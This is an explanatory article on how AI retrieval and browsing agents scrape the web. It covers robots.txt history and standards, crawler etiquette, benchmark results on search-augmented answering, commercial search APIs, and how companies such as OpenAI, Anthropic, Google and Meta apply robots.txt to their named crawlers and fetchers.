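# Web scraping for AI retrieval and browsing agents: purposes, customs and access rules

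## How programs read the web, and the customs they followed

Web scraping is the use of a program to extract content from web pages, for any purpose. Search engines have depended on it since the early 1990s. In the 2020s, companies that build on language models began scraping for a new reason, to let their systems answer questions and carry out tasks by reading the live web. Language models are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce text. Some of the companies' systems use pages the developer collected beforehand. Others fetch a page when a person asks for something, or operate a web browser for that person by clicking and typing.

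Developers may see such a visit as a reader using a new kind of browser, while site owners, who run websites and decide their access rules, may see it as a robot that ignored the rules for robots. Those rules are about thirty years old and developed around search engines. They are easier to understand with some idea of what happens when a program asks for a page.

### One request

Every visit to a web page begins with a request. The software on the visitor's side, the client, looks up the numerical address of the machine that holds the site, the server, and sends it a few lines of text. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, wrote the first widely used rules for automated visitors, and Koster (1996), in *A Method for Web Robots Control*, gave this specimen of a request from an imaginary company called FigTree:

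```
GET / HTTP/1.0
User-agent: FigTree/0.1 Robot libwww-perl/5.04
```

The first line requests "/", the site's front page, using version 1.0 of HTTP, the protocol that web clients and servers share. The second line is the user-agent string, in which the visiting software identifies itself. This one gives a name and version number, the word "Robot", and the programming library that FigTree's engineers used. Requests today carry more information but follow the same pattern. The server sends back a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page, a number in the 500s for a server error) and, if the request succeeded, the page. A browser then repeats the exchange for each picture on the page. The server plays no part in what happens to the text afterwards.

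A request leaves an entry in the server's log that records the numerical address it came from, the time, the page and the user-agent string. Site owners have to work out from this who visited. In the *Web Robots FAQ* (The Web Robots Pages, about 1996), Koster told them to look for visitors that retrieved many documents in a short time, unusual user-agent strings, and repeated requests for a file named robots.txt.

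Each of these clues is weak. A numerical address belongs to a machine or a network, which may serve thousands of people or may be a rented computer in a data centre. The operator, the company or person running the program, can write anything in the user-agent string, and nothing in the request proves it true unless the operator adds a cryptographic signature. The documentation of Fossil (2013), a program for tracking versions of source code, describes a trick its developers once used against robots posing as browsers. The links on their pages did not work until a short script activated them. People's browsers ran the script, but most robots did not. In August 2026 the developers added a correction saying that most robots now send normal-looking user-agent strings and run scripts too.

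The log does not record who will read the page or why. Two optional HTTP fields could help a little. *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993) urged robot writers to put an email address in the "From" field and to use the "Referer" field, which normally holds the page a visitor came from, to tell server maintainers why the robot was visiting. But a client can leave both blank, and a student's browser, a search engine and a program that summarises the page for somebody else can all send identical requests. The name "user agent" does not show that a person is waiting for the page either. The header kept that name after search engines' programs began to send it with nobody waiting, and so did the general term, as van Kesteren (2009) pointed out on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, one of the web's standards bodies.

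### Crawlers and indexes

A crawler is a program that visits many pages on its operator's schedule, usually by following links, to build an index or a dataset. Older texts call it a robot, a spider or a wanderer. It starts from a list of addresses, fetches a page, copies out the links, adds the new ones to the list and goes to the next address. According to The Web Robots Pages, the starting list in the mid-1990s tended to hold popular sites and "What's New" pages with many links, plus addresses people had submitted by hand.

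An index is a database of which words occur on which pages. A search engine consults it to answer each query without visiting the web again. Some early crawlers stored only the titles of pages or their first few paragraphs, and others stored every word. The web was small enough for a university team to try to map it. *Ethical Web Agents* (Eichmann, 1994) reported that a single run of Eichmann's spider in February 1994 had covered about 36,000 documents and 182,000 links.

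Scraping does not have to involve crawling. O'Reilly's *Web Robots*, a textbook chapter, describes a program that requests prices from stock-market servers every few minutes and graphs them. It extracts data from the same few places without following links.

### robots.txt

Early crawlers often caused problems for the servers they visited. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) reports that in 1993 and 1994 robots swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, followed endless trees of machine-generated pages, and triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. Koster, who maintained a web server at the software company Nexor, described a robot's visit from the week of writing in *Robots in the Web* (1995). The server had been running fine for weeks but crashed after the robot made 170 requests in a row.

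Koster's remedy, suggested in 1993, was a text file that site owners would place at a fixed address, /robots.txt, for robots to read before anything else. On 30 June 1994, robot authors and other interested people on a mailing list agreed on a revised version. Three days later, Koster (1994) wrote in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation either already used the method or would soon.

Here is a short file of the kind, for an imaginary museum:

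```
# Rules for the museum's website
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/press/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ArchiveBot
Disallow:
```

Line by line, under the present standard:

- The line that starts with "#" is a comment for human readers, and crawlers skip it.
- "User-agent: *" opens a group of rules for every crawler that has no group of its own.
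- "Disallow: /search" is a request to stay away from any address whose path begins with those characters. A page called /search-tips therefore falls under it as well, perhaps to the museum's surprise.
- "Disallow: /drafts/" covers everything inside the drafts folder.
- "Allow: /drafts/press/" makes an exception for one folder within it. Where two rules match the same page, the longer one wins.
- "User-agent: ExampleBot" opens a group for one crawler by name. Every path begins with a slash, so the single slash below it is a request to keep out of the whole site.
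- "User-agent: ArchiveBot", followed by an empty "Disallow", leaves that crawler free to go anywhere. It can enter even /search and /drafts/, because a crawler with its own group disregards the general one.

A crawler's name links its requests to the rules in a site's robots.txt file. The crawler's operator picks a short name, puts it in the user-agent string and documents it. The site owner finds the name in the log and can then write rules for it. If an operator sends no name, or a borrowed one, the owner can't use the name to identify the crawler and write rules for it.

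For twenty-five years the method had no official status, and developers filled the gaps differently, as Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted when the company set out to have it standardised. Some of the differences affected which pages a robot would visit. The 1994 text had no "Allow" line. Koster added one in 1996 but had robots apply the first matching rule in the file, so a robot following his version would stay out of the museum's press folder. He also advised robots to treat the entire site as closed if the server answered a request for robots.txt with a "forbidden" code, whereas the present standard allows the crawler to visit everything in that case.

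That standard is RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, published in September 2022 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains internet technical standards. Koster wrote it with Illyes and two other Google employees. It settles the order of precedence among rules, tells crawlers to treat a site as off limits while its server is failing, and advises them not to rely on a copy of robots.txt more than 24 hours old. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes adding a line to the file for stating how others may use the site's content.

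The RFC only briefly addresses which programs its rules cover. Its abstract refers to "automatic clients known as crawlers". Its introduction mentions a browser as a client that displays a page, then turns to crawlers, giving search engines, which follow links from page to page, as the only example. It does not mention programs that fetch a single page because a user has just asked for it. The rules might cover such a program because it is an automated client, but it does not follow links from page to page. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), a later draft that shares an author with the RFC, defines crawlers more narrowly, as working "without direct human initiation of individual requests". That definition excludes a program that fetches one page at a user's command. However, the draft was an individual proposal with no formal standing, and it expired after six months,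 in October 2026.

The RFC is much clearer about the force of the rules, which crawlers "are requested to honor" and which "are not a form of access authorization." Its many capitalised MUSTs are conditions for following the standard correctly and carry no penalty, though they can mislead a reader used to legal texts. Koster and colleagues recommend that site owners who want to keep visitors out use real security measures, such as a password. They also warn that robots.txt is public, so listing private folders in it tells everyone where to look. The 1994 text already stated that the standard "is not enforced by anybody".

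### Crawler etiquette

robots.txt dealt only with where a crawler might go. Manners covered the rest, and Koster had written those down first. The guidelines of 1993 open by asking whether the reader really needs a robot at all. Anyone who does should name it in the user-agent string, leave an email address, announce the robot on a newsgroup before starting it, and stay logged in while it runs so that angry strangers can get in touch. One page a minute is much better than one a second, Koster wrote, and one every five minutes "is better still". Running the robot once every two months was probably too often. Robots should leave search boxes and forms alone. If a site's owner puts up a barrier, the robot's author should not go round it to prove a point. Someone had done this to Koster, who confessed to having been "ready to strangle this person".

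The numbers are now dated, but the customs have changed little. In 2026, Illyes and colleagues ask that crawlers obey robots.txt, use a recognisable name, slow down when a server is under strain, visit at quiet hours, and not try to get past logins, paywalls or the puzzles that sites use to tell people from machines. They also ask operators to publish their crawlers' IP addresses and keep a web page explaining what they do with the data. They say the vast majority of large crawlers already behave this way, though this describes custom and is not a measurement of compliance.

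Nobody enforced these rules, and in the early years people followed them partly to protect their reputations. Koster wrote in 1995 of "considerable public pressure" on robot authors, who were few, shared a mailing list and appeared by name on a public list of active robots. Complying was also easy, since reading the file takes only one extra request.

Sites also benefited from being crawled. The 1993 guidelines end with a plea to robot authors to "do something back" for the people whose machines they use, by which Koster meant publishing the results for everyone. Search engines turned this into a more specific bargain. A site owner let the crawler in and bore the cost of serving it, and in return the site appeared in the index and people searching for its subject clicked through to it. There was no contract, and either side could leave, the owner by writing two lines in robots.txt and the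 search engine by dropping the site. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on AI and crawling, where one participant remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it" (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026). According to their *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, participants saw search crawling as at least partly in publishers' interest, because it brought them traffic and attention, but found no such symbiosis in crawling for AI training.

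### What the customs took for granted

These customs relied on crawlers being few and well known, which nobody in 1994 had much reason to spell out. Eichmann counted "twenty-odd spiders" documented at the time, and Koster asked server administrators to write in if they spotted a new one. A file that identifies crawlers by name depends on its author knowing the names, and a site owner could keep up with twenty.

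Meanwhile, it was people who read the pages. The 1994 standard defined robots as programs that retrieve linked pages recursively. Koster's FAQ added a little later that ordinary browsers are not robots, because a human operates them and they do not automatically retrieve linked documents other than pictures. At the time, the two tests, whether a human was in charge and whether the program followed links automatically, nearly always gave the same answer. The bargain with search engines also depended on human readers, since a visit benefits a site only if a person sees the advertisement, subscribes or learns who wrote the page.

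Crawling and reading also happened separately. A crawler visited a page on its operator's schedule, and a reader later followed a link to it in their own browser. robots.txt applied to the crawler's visit, and no similar rule was needed for the reader's.

Fish Search was an early exception, and it caused a quarrel. It was an addition to Mosaic, a popular browser of the time, that followed links automatically for the user and discarded the results when the session ended. Koster recorded one copy fetching 25 documents in under a minute. In 1995 Koster called the number of possible users the most dangerous thing about such tools, and doubted that the community should tolerate robots that benefited one person and gave nothing back. Koster concluded that developers should not distribute them to the public at all, and some had already agreed to cancel releases.

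Eichmann took a milder view, arguing that agents were too useful for people to give up, even if the agents had to imitate human users to escape detection. Eichmann therefore proposed separate duties for "service agents", which build a public resource, and "user agents", which work for a particular individual. Both should be traceable and limit the load they put on servers, but only service agents are given a duty to respect the constraints that server operators set.

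## Retrieval and grounding: why developers fetch pages for a model

A language model can answer many questions without web access. During training, its developer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training text well. The parameters then encode much of that text's content. But the text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so later events can't have affected the parameters. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, give the example of asking which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. The answer comes from a single day's market report, and retraining a model daily to include such news isn't practical.

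Rare facts are a less obvious problem, because the answer may well have been in the training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes 2,104 questions whose answers are all on Wikipedia, which most people in the field assume every developer trains on. One is about the boiling point of triphosgene, and another is about who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, GPT-5 55.7% and the smaller GPT-5 mini 16.0%, though GPT-5 mini declined to answer about two-thirds of them. The questions are deliberately hard, because the test's makers kept only those that five other models had got wrong.

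Models recall facts about famous subjects much better than facts about obscure ones. In *ShadowBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled more than 98% of the facts about well-known subjects when asked directly, while the best models recalled about 78% for obscure subjects in entertainment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the size again.

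Users also want to check what they read, and a model's parameters hold no record of which page a fact came from. If software finds a page and gives its text to the model along with the question, the answer can link to the page. Developers use the term "grounding" for tying a model's answer to retrieved sources so that it can be current and checked. However, *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a model can attach a citation to a sentence without having relied on the source.

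### What search adds to accuracy

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on two sets of questions; the experiments in the current version date from August 2026. The first set had 783 questions about facts from before May 2024 that the models could in principle know, such as who ran a certain company in 2021. Each model answered these once with its search tool off and once with it on. For the second set, Kale rewrote 288 questions into the present tense, such as who runs the company now, choosing ones whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. A model could search at most twice per question, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted wording.

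| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | New facts, built-in search | New facts, Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search helped every model, and the smaller ones most. On the new facts, no model answered any question correctly without searching, yet each model failed to search on between 6% and 12.5% of those questions. For the last column, Kale used a script that searched Google for every question, took the titles and snippets of the top two results, and had the model summarise them before answering. This beat every built-in tool by at least 19 points. Missed searches explain only part of the gap, and Kale warns that the test compares whole systems and doesn't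 isolate search quality.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that GPT-5 got 418 questions wrong without search, but 75.5% accuracy on 783 questions implies only about 192 errors. The counts for GPT-5 mini do match its accuracy without search. On the 607 older questions for which GPT-5 mini searched, searching corrected 246 wrong answers and made 26 right answers wrong. Searching also made the model overconfident. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1.

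Pathirage and Srijomkwan found a similar gain with a different design. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, with "not enough information" as a fifth option. With search, GPT-5 mini went from 37% to 83% correct and Grok 4 Fast from 24% to 83%. On 200 general-knowledge questions, both scored at least 99% without search and, when given the tool, used it on only two. Mistral Small could also search but did so on only 20% of the news questions, and it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. Cues such as "recent" or a year also prompted searches, so part of what looks like a model recognising the limits of its knowledge is a response to phrasing.

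The benefit of fetching pages depends on what the model already knows. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on looking up entries in the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9% and multiplied the cost by 45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, at 538 times the cost. For longer answers, OpenAI measured how often GPT-5's reasoning version made false claims on FActScore, a test built on short biographies. The rate was 3.7% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The best models of December 2026 are newer and probably recall more, but they have knowledge cutoffs too.

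### From question to answer

The general method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents when a user asks a question and puts them in the model's context before it answers. The context is the text the model receives with a request, which it can use without having been trained on it. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, and the next user's conversation starts without the retrieved text.

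The process usually begins with the model writing search queries, because people's questions often make poor ones. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries behind ChatGPT's answers. In the fast settings of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, none of the observed queries repeated the user's exact words, and about two-thirds of the answers to Chinese questions relied on searches only in English. Software sends the query to an index, either the developer's own or a search service's, and gets back a ranked list of addresses, titles and snippets.

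Next, a program requests each promising page as a browser would, but the response may contain almost no text because many sites use scripts to add it after the page loads. The program can render the page by running those scripts, which takes more time and computing power. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the feature that lets Claude open a web address, lists pages that rely on scripts in this way as unsupported.

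Software then strips out menus, code and layout to leave plain text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers pay by the token. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF, so passing on everything gets expensive. To reduce the cost, developers often use software that cuts each page into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. The software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and keeps the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. In the newer version of Anthropic's tool, Claude can instead write a short program that filters the page before the text enters the context.

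Finally, the selected text goes into the context with its titles and addresses, and the model writes an answer with markers that the software turns into links. The system often searches again before answering. OpenAI recommends its reasoning models for questions that need several sources because they can refine their searches as they read. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's reasoning setting averaged 3.2 rounds of searching per answer. The model restricted a quarter of its queries to a particular site in the first round and more than half in later rounds.

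A system can also answer from the search results without opening the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that all five research systems it checked cited mostly from search results rather than from pages they had opened. Skipping the search is harder, since *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) traced 22,315 addresses cited by an OpenAI model and found that the model's searches had returned every one. A page that the index lacks or ranks too low therefore has little chance of being cited, however good it is.

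Most failures happen early in the process. When Kale's models searched and still got an older fact wrong, the cause was a bad query in 50% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and poor or outdated sources in most of the rest. The model retrieved the right text but misused it in only 11% to 17% of cases.

### One question traced

Selvam and Ghosh followed one question through such a system. A traveller who rarely goes abroad and was returning to the United States asked whether to use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry, two schemes for getting through border checks faster. The model, GPT-5.4, wrote three queries: one comparing the schemes, one on where Mobile Passport Control is available and who can use it, and one on Global Entry's fee and interview.

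The queries went to Exa, a commercial search service, which returned five results for each. The first query's results all came from the US border agency's own sites, with the Mobile Passport Control page first and a Global Entry FAQ fifth. Exa supplied up to 10,000 characters of text with each result, so the model received at most 150,000 characters, or 37,500 tokens by Anthropic's rule of thumb. The pages that Selvam and Ghosh sampled averaged 1,205 words. Fifteen pages of that length come to about 18,000 words, or roughly sixty pages of a paperback, for a question that might be answered in two sentences. The answer depended on one short fact: Mobile Passport Control is free, and Global Entry costs $120 for five years.

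The model itself opened no pages. Exa made whatever visit produced the text, so the model's own activity would not appear in the border agency's log.

Across the whole study, the typical answer cited six different pages. Selvam and Ghosh then reran the last step with the same text in a different order. Over 113 pairs of pages, moving a page up raised its chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and a second set of pairs showed no effect. One page, the Global Entry FAQ, was cited when they moved it to first place but not when it stayed fifth. Pages in first place are cited far more often than pages in fifth (85.1% against 42.8%), but this seems to be mostly because search engines put the more relevant pages first.

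ChatGPT finds many more pages than it cites. For its fast GPT-5.5 setting, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.45 queries, 23.5 pages found and 6.5 pages cited per answer. GPT-5.4's reasoning setting averaged 11.8 queries, 73.5 pages found and 7.8 cited.

### Where developers get the pages

Developers have the most independence when they crawl the web and build their own index. They control what goes in and how fresh it is, but they have to run a search engine, which few companies can afford. The least independent option is a licensed feed, in which a site delivers its content under contract. Reddit has such a deal with Google worth millions of dollars, according to Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025). A feed can be complete and up to date, and it settles the question of permission. But each feed covers only one source, so the passport question above would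 need a different contract from a question about triphosgene.

Many sites offer an official interface, or API, through which programs can request structured data on published terms. For general questions, search engine APIs mattered most because a single one could lead to nearly any page. Microsoft sold such access to Bing for years, and Neowin reported that even the rival search engine DuckDuckGo built on it. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft gave three months' notice that it would close the service, according to PPC Land (2025), and Microsoft confirms that it retired the public Bing APIs on 11 August. It directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, a feature that feeds web data to AI agents on Microsoft's own cloud platform. PPC Land reported that the replacement costs 40% to 483% more, and Neowin quoted a complaint that it withholds the raw content of the results. Developers could no longer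 buy a plain list of Bing results from Microsoft to process with another company's model.

Google is also withdrawing its Custom Search JSON API, which Kale's script used. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* lists it as closed to new customers and due to end on 1 January 2027. The API costs $5 per 1,000 queries after the first 100 each day, with a limit of 10,000 queries a day, enough for only about 850 answers at 11.8 queries each. According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, existing users can use a product that searches up to 50 domains, and anyone who needs the whole web can register interest through a form. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that prices for the full index are quoted individually.

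Other companies now offer replacements. Parallel (2026) advertises ranked addresses and excerpts for AI agents at $1 per 1,000 requests. Searlo's *Google Custom Search JSON API is closed to new customers* advertises full Google results from $0.30 per 1,000. These are the sellers' own figures, but they suggest that prices are now far below what Google used to charge. Some sellers depend on other companies' indexes. Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, an investor report, notes that Tavily, which sells search to agent developers, doesn't own the index it uses and has to find a substitute when a supplier withdraws.

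Developers can also get search results by scraping them. SerpApi sends automated queries to Google, copies the results pages and sells the contents as structured data. Google sued the company in December 2025. Researchers also use SerpApi, as Jiang and colleagues did to get the Google results for their comparison. Once developers have page addresses, they can use page-to-text tools to fetch the pages and extract the text. Anthropic charges nothing for its own tool beyond the tokens the text uses.

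Many of these routes involve scraping, either by the developer or by a paid supplier. Developers scrape mainly for coverage, since a user may ask about anything and the answer may be on the site of a small museum that has no API and nobody to negotiate a licence. The page is public, so a program only has to request it. Scraping also lets a developer keep the full text and use it with any model. The search companies' withdrawal has probably strengthened these incentives, since the official substitutes cost more, cover less or are tied to a platform. Licences and APIs are still better for constantly changing figures or material behind a login.

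### Retrieval and training compared

Developers also scrape the web to train models, and a request for a page can look the same whether it is for training or retrieval. The two uses differ in when the page is fetched and what happens to the text afterward.

| | Scraping for training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the model exists, often months before any question | When a user asks, or earlier to fill an index |
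| Repetition | One copy can serve a whole training run | Each question may bring a new request |
| Storage | A dataset of copies, and traces in the parameters for as long as anyone uses the model | Text in the context for one conversation, sometimes also a cache or index |
| Source | Usually unnamed | Usually named, with a link |
| Who benefits | The developer and all later users | The developer, the user who asked, and the site if that user follows the link |

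Training can leave more than general knowledge in a model's parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that larger models memorise more of their training text. Removing one page's influence from a trained model's parameters is far harder than deleting the page from a retrieval system, which will then answer without it.

Caching makes retrieval more like training, because the page may be fetched before the user asks the question. Anthropic's fetch tool keeps copies of pages to avoid requesting them again, and the company warns that the text may not match the current page. By default, the web search that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers for OpenAI models uses only a stored snapshot of the web and doesn't visit live pages. With caching, a page fetched for one user on Monday might be used to answer another user on Thursday, without a correction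 the site made on Tuesday. Using a cached page is still retrieval, though, because the answer can name the page and the copy is a separate file that the operator can replace or delete.

An index kept for years is harder to classify. A crawler fills it in advance with copies of millions of pages, so in timing, repetition and length of storage it resembles a training dataset more than a single fetch for a waiting user. It still differs from a training dataset in its use, because the system looks up individual documents, gives their text to the model and can identify their sources. That difference depends on the operator continuing to use the index this way, since the same files could later go into a training run without another visit to any site.

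Training and retrieval can also be combined in one model. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes models that learn to use search during their initial training, when models ordinarily just absorb text. One with 1.4 billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 26.4% of 500 questions correctly with search and 8.4% without, while an ordinary model of the same size reached 10.2%. The search-trained model had learned to use the pages it was given, but showed no sign of having memorised more facts. The training still needed text, and a site owner cannot tell from a crawler's requests whether the pages will go into an index, a training set or both.

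## Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents: the kinds of automated visit

Three programs might visit a museum's website on the same morning. A crawler copies every page it can reach for a search index. A user-triggered fetcher requests only the page of opening hours, because somebody has just asked a chatbot whether the museum is open today. A browsing agent opens the ticket page in a browser, chooses a date, fills in a name and stops at the payment form. These programs differ in four ways.

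| | Crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the visit | The operator's schedule | A user's request a moment earlier | A task that a user has set |
| Who chooses the pages | The operator's software, usually by following links | The user, by giving an address, or the model, from search results | The model, one step at a time |
| Where the software runs | The operator's servers | The operator's servers | The operator's servers or the user's own browser |
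| What the operator keeps | Copies of pages, in an index or a dataset | Text in the context of one conversation, sometimes also a cached copy | Text or screenshots in the context of one task |

Google's definitions are close to these. Google calls any program that automatically discovers and scans websites a crawler, and compares a fetcher to wget, a simple download tool, because it typically makes a single request for a user. A crawler may copy a page that nobody ever asks about, whereas a fetcher makes more visits when users ask more questions. Both mostly read pages, but a browsing agent can also submit a form or book a table, which the site then has to process.

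### Agents on a server and agents in the user's browser

Some browsing agents run on the operator's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has one called Cloud browser, which signs its requests so that sites can verify their source. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, at launch the browser can't sign in to websites or complete payments. The museum would therefore see a visitor from OpenAI's network with no account and no history. Anthropic also hosts browsers for Claude, under the name Claude-Agent.

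Other agents run inside the user's own browser, either as an extension to an ordinary browser or as part of one built around a model, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's Atlas. According to *The cyborg session*, an analysis by the security company CHEQ, such an agent uses the person's internet address, signed-in session and cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. The agent therefore looks to the museum's server like the member who logged in last week. CHEQ thinks the industry is moving this way partly because people hesitate to give their passwords to a remote machine, and partly because running a separate virtual computer for every session is expensive.

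An agent in the user's browser can reach far more than a crawler can. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (December 2025), a paper mainly about the privacy risks this creates, lists stored passwords, email, calendars and financial accounts. An agent can also work behind a login without sharing the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a separate built-in browser for tasks the user hands over, such as collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's portal. This browser leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user includes them. Claude in Chrome, by contrast, works on the page the user already has open, with whatever accounts are signed in.

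A hosted agent can identify itself by name and connect from addresses that its operator publishes. An agent in a user's own browser may send the same requests as the browser would. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, describes these agents as substantially harder to tell from people than older bots.

### The companies' named clients

The table shows the main named clients that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Meta run, with each company's stated policy on robots.txt. The purposes listed for Meta's clients come from PPC Land's summary of Meta's documentation.

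| Operator | Client | Purpose | Does robots.txt apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Collecting pages that may go into training | Yes |
| | OAI-SearchBot | Finding sites for ChatGPT's search | Yes, though a blocked site can still appear as a link |
| | OAI-AdsBot | Checking pages submitted as advertisements | Not stated |
| | ChatGPT-User | Fetching pages for a user's question | "May not apply" |
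| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Collecting pages that may go into training | Yes |
| | Claude-SearchBot | Indexing pages to improve search results | Yes |
| | Claude-User | Fetching pages for a user's question | Yes |
| Google | Googlebot | Crawling for Google Search | Yes, for automatic crawls |
| | GoogleOther | Crawling for various product teams, including internal research | Yes, for automatic crawls |
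| Google | Google-GeminiNotebook (formerly Google-NotebookLM) | Fetching addresses that users add as sources | Generally no |
| | Google-Agent | Browsing and acting for a user | Generally no |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Building a search index | Yes, though Perplexity may still index a blocked page's headline and a short summary |
| | Perplexity-User | Fetching pages for a user's question | Not covered in the company's help article |
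| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Training models and indexing content | Yes |
| | Meta-WebIndexer | Improving Meta AI's search results | Yes |
| | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetching links that users ask for | May bypass it |
| | Meta-ExternalAds | Crawling for advertising and business products | Yes |
| | FacebookExternalHit | Making previews of shared links | May bypass it for security checks |

Publishers use the separate names to block some crawlers and not others. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis of 70 publishers, found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. Many evidently object to training but still want to appear in ChatGPT's search.

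The companies agree that robots.txt applies to their ordinary crawlers but disagree about whether it applies to fetches triggered by a user. Google, Meta and OpenAI say the file may not apply to these fetches because a user requested them. Anthropic says its Claude-User client also visits sites when people ask Claude questions, but it lets site owners block the client with two lines in robots.txt. It warns that doing so may make a site less visible to Claude's users. To keep out Google's user-triggered fetchers, an owner would generally have to block them at the server. Whether a user's request should exempt a program from robots.txt is disputed.

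PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as to its two crawlers. Four months earlier, in a test described in Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, ChatGPT-User had stopped when the file disallowed it. OpenAI now writes that robots.txt rules "may not apply", so a site owner can't tell whether a particular visit will follow them. Perplexity reported a change in the opposite direction. Its users could once request a summary of a page that robots.txt blocked, but Perplexity wrote in a help article that it had disabled this feature to prevent misuse. The article is more than a year old, however, and doesn't mention Perplexity-User.

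According to PPC Land, Meta also connects Meta-ExternalFetcher with "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities". Meta's reason for bypassing robots.txt is that a user requested the visit, but the visit may also benefit Meta's own development work.

### Google-Agent

Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026, with a rollout over the following weeks, according to Google's *Changelog*. The name covers agents on Google's servers that navigate the web and perform actions when a user asks. In May, Google gave Project Mariner, its experimental browsing agent, as an example. Google publishes a separate list of Google-Agent's internet addresses. The agent's user-agent string for mobile pages describes the Chrome browser on an old Android phone, with "Google-Agent" added near the end.

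Google put Google-Agent on its list of user-triggered fetchers, most of which do far less. One checks a code that proves who owns a site, another reads pages aloud, and another creates link previews in chat messages. Rijo (2026), in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent*, reports that Google expects Google-Agent to search, filter results, add items to a cart and make bookings, which is far more than a download tool does with a single request. Google seems to have classified the agent by what triggers it, so the list's general exemption from robots.txt covered it too.

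Rijo was writing about a guide that Google published on 17 November for site owners who want to let the agent in. Google asks them to have their security services skip the usual robot tests for verified requests, and explains why a site may still block the agent after its owner decides to allow it. For example, many sites limit how many requests they accept from one internet address. Requests from many Google users come from the same pool of addresses, so these sites treat many customers as one visitor making a large number of requests. Security software may also block the request that adds an item to a cart.

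Google says that Google-Agent will generally ignore robots.txt rules, but some site owners have written rules for it anyway. In November 2026, 7% of the top websites tracked by the directory Known Agents had such rules, according to the directory's *What is Google-Agent?*. Google's definition includes only agents on its own servers, so it excludes a model driving a person's own copy of Chrome, even if that model makes the same booking on the same site.

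### Classifying visits by purpose

Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, classifies automated visitors by what they are for. In July 2026, Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced three categories that its customers can allow or block separately:

- **Search** means collecting or indexing a site's content in order to answer questions about it later.
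- **Agent** means automated activity for a person, usually in real time. It includes chatbots' fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, and agents that drive a browser.
- **Training** means taking content to train or fine-tune a model.

Agent thus combines user-triggered fetchers with browsing agents, while crawlers fall under Search or Training depending on what the operator does with the pages. This division probably suits publishers who object to training more than to search. Its weakness is that a site owner can't observe what happens to a page after the server sends it. Lee and Becker also write that site owners should expect visitors or other fair compensation in return for Search. This view of what operators owe doesn't help identify a search crawler, because a crawler that fills an index and sends no visitors back would still meet the rest of the definition.

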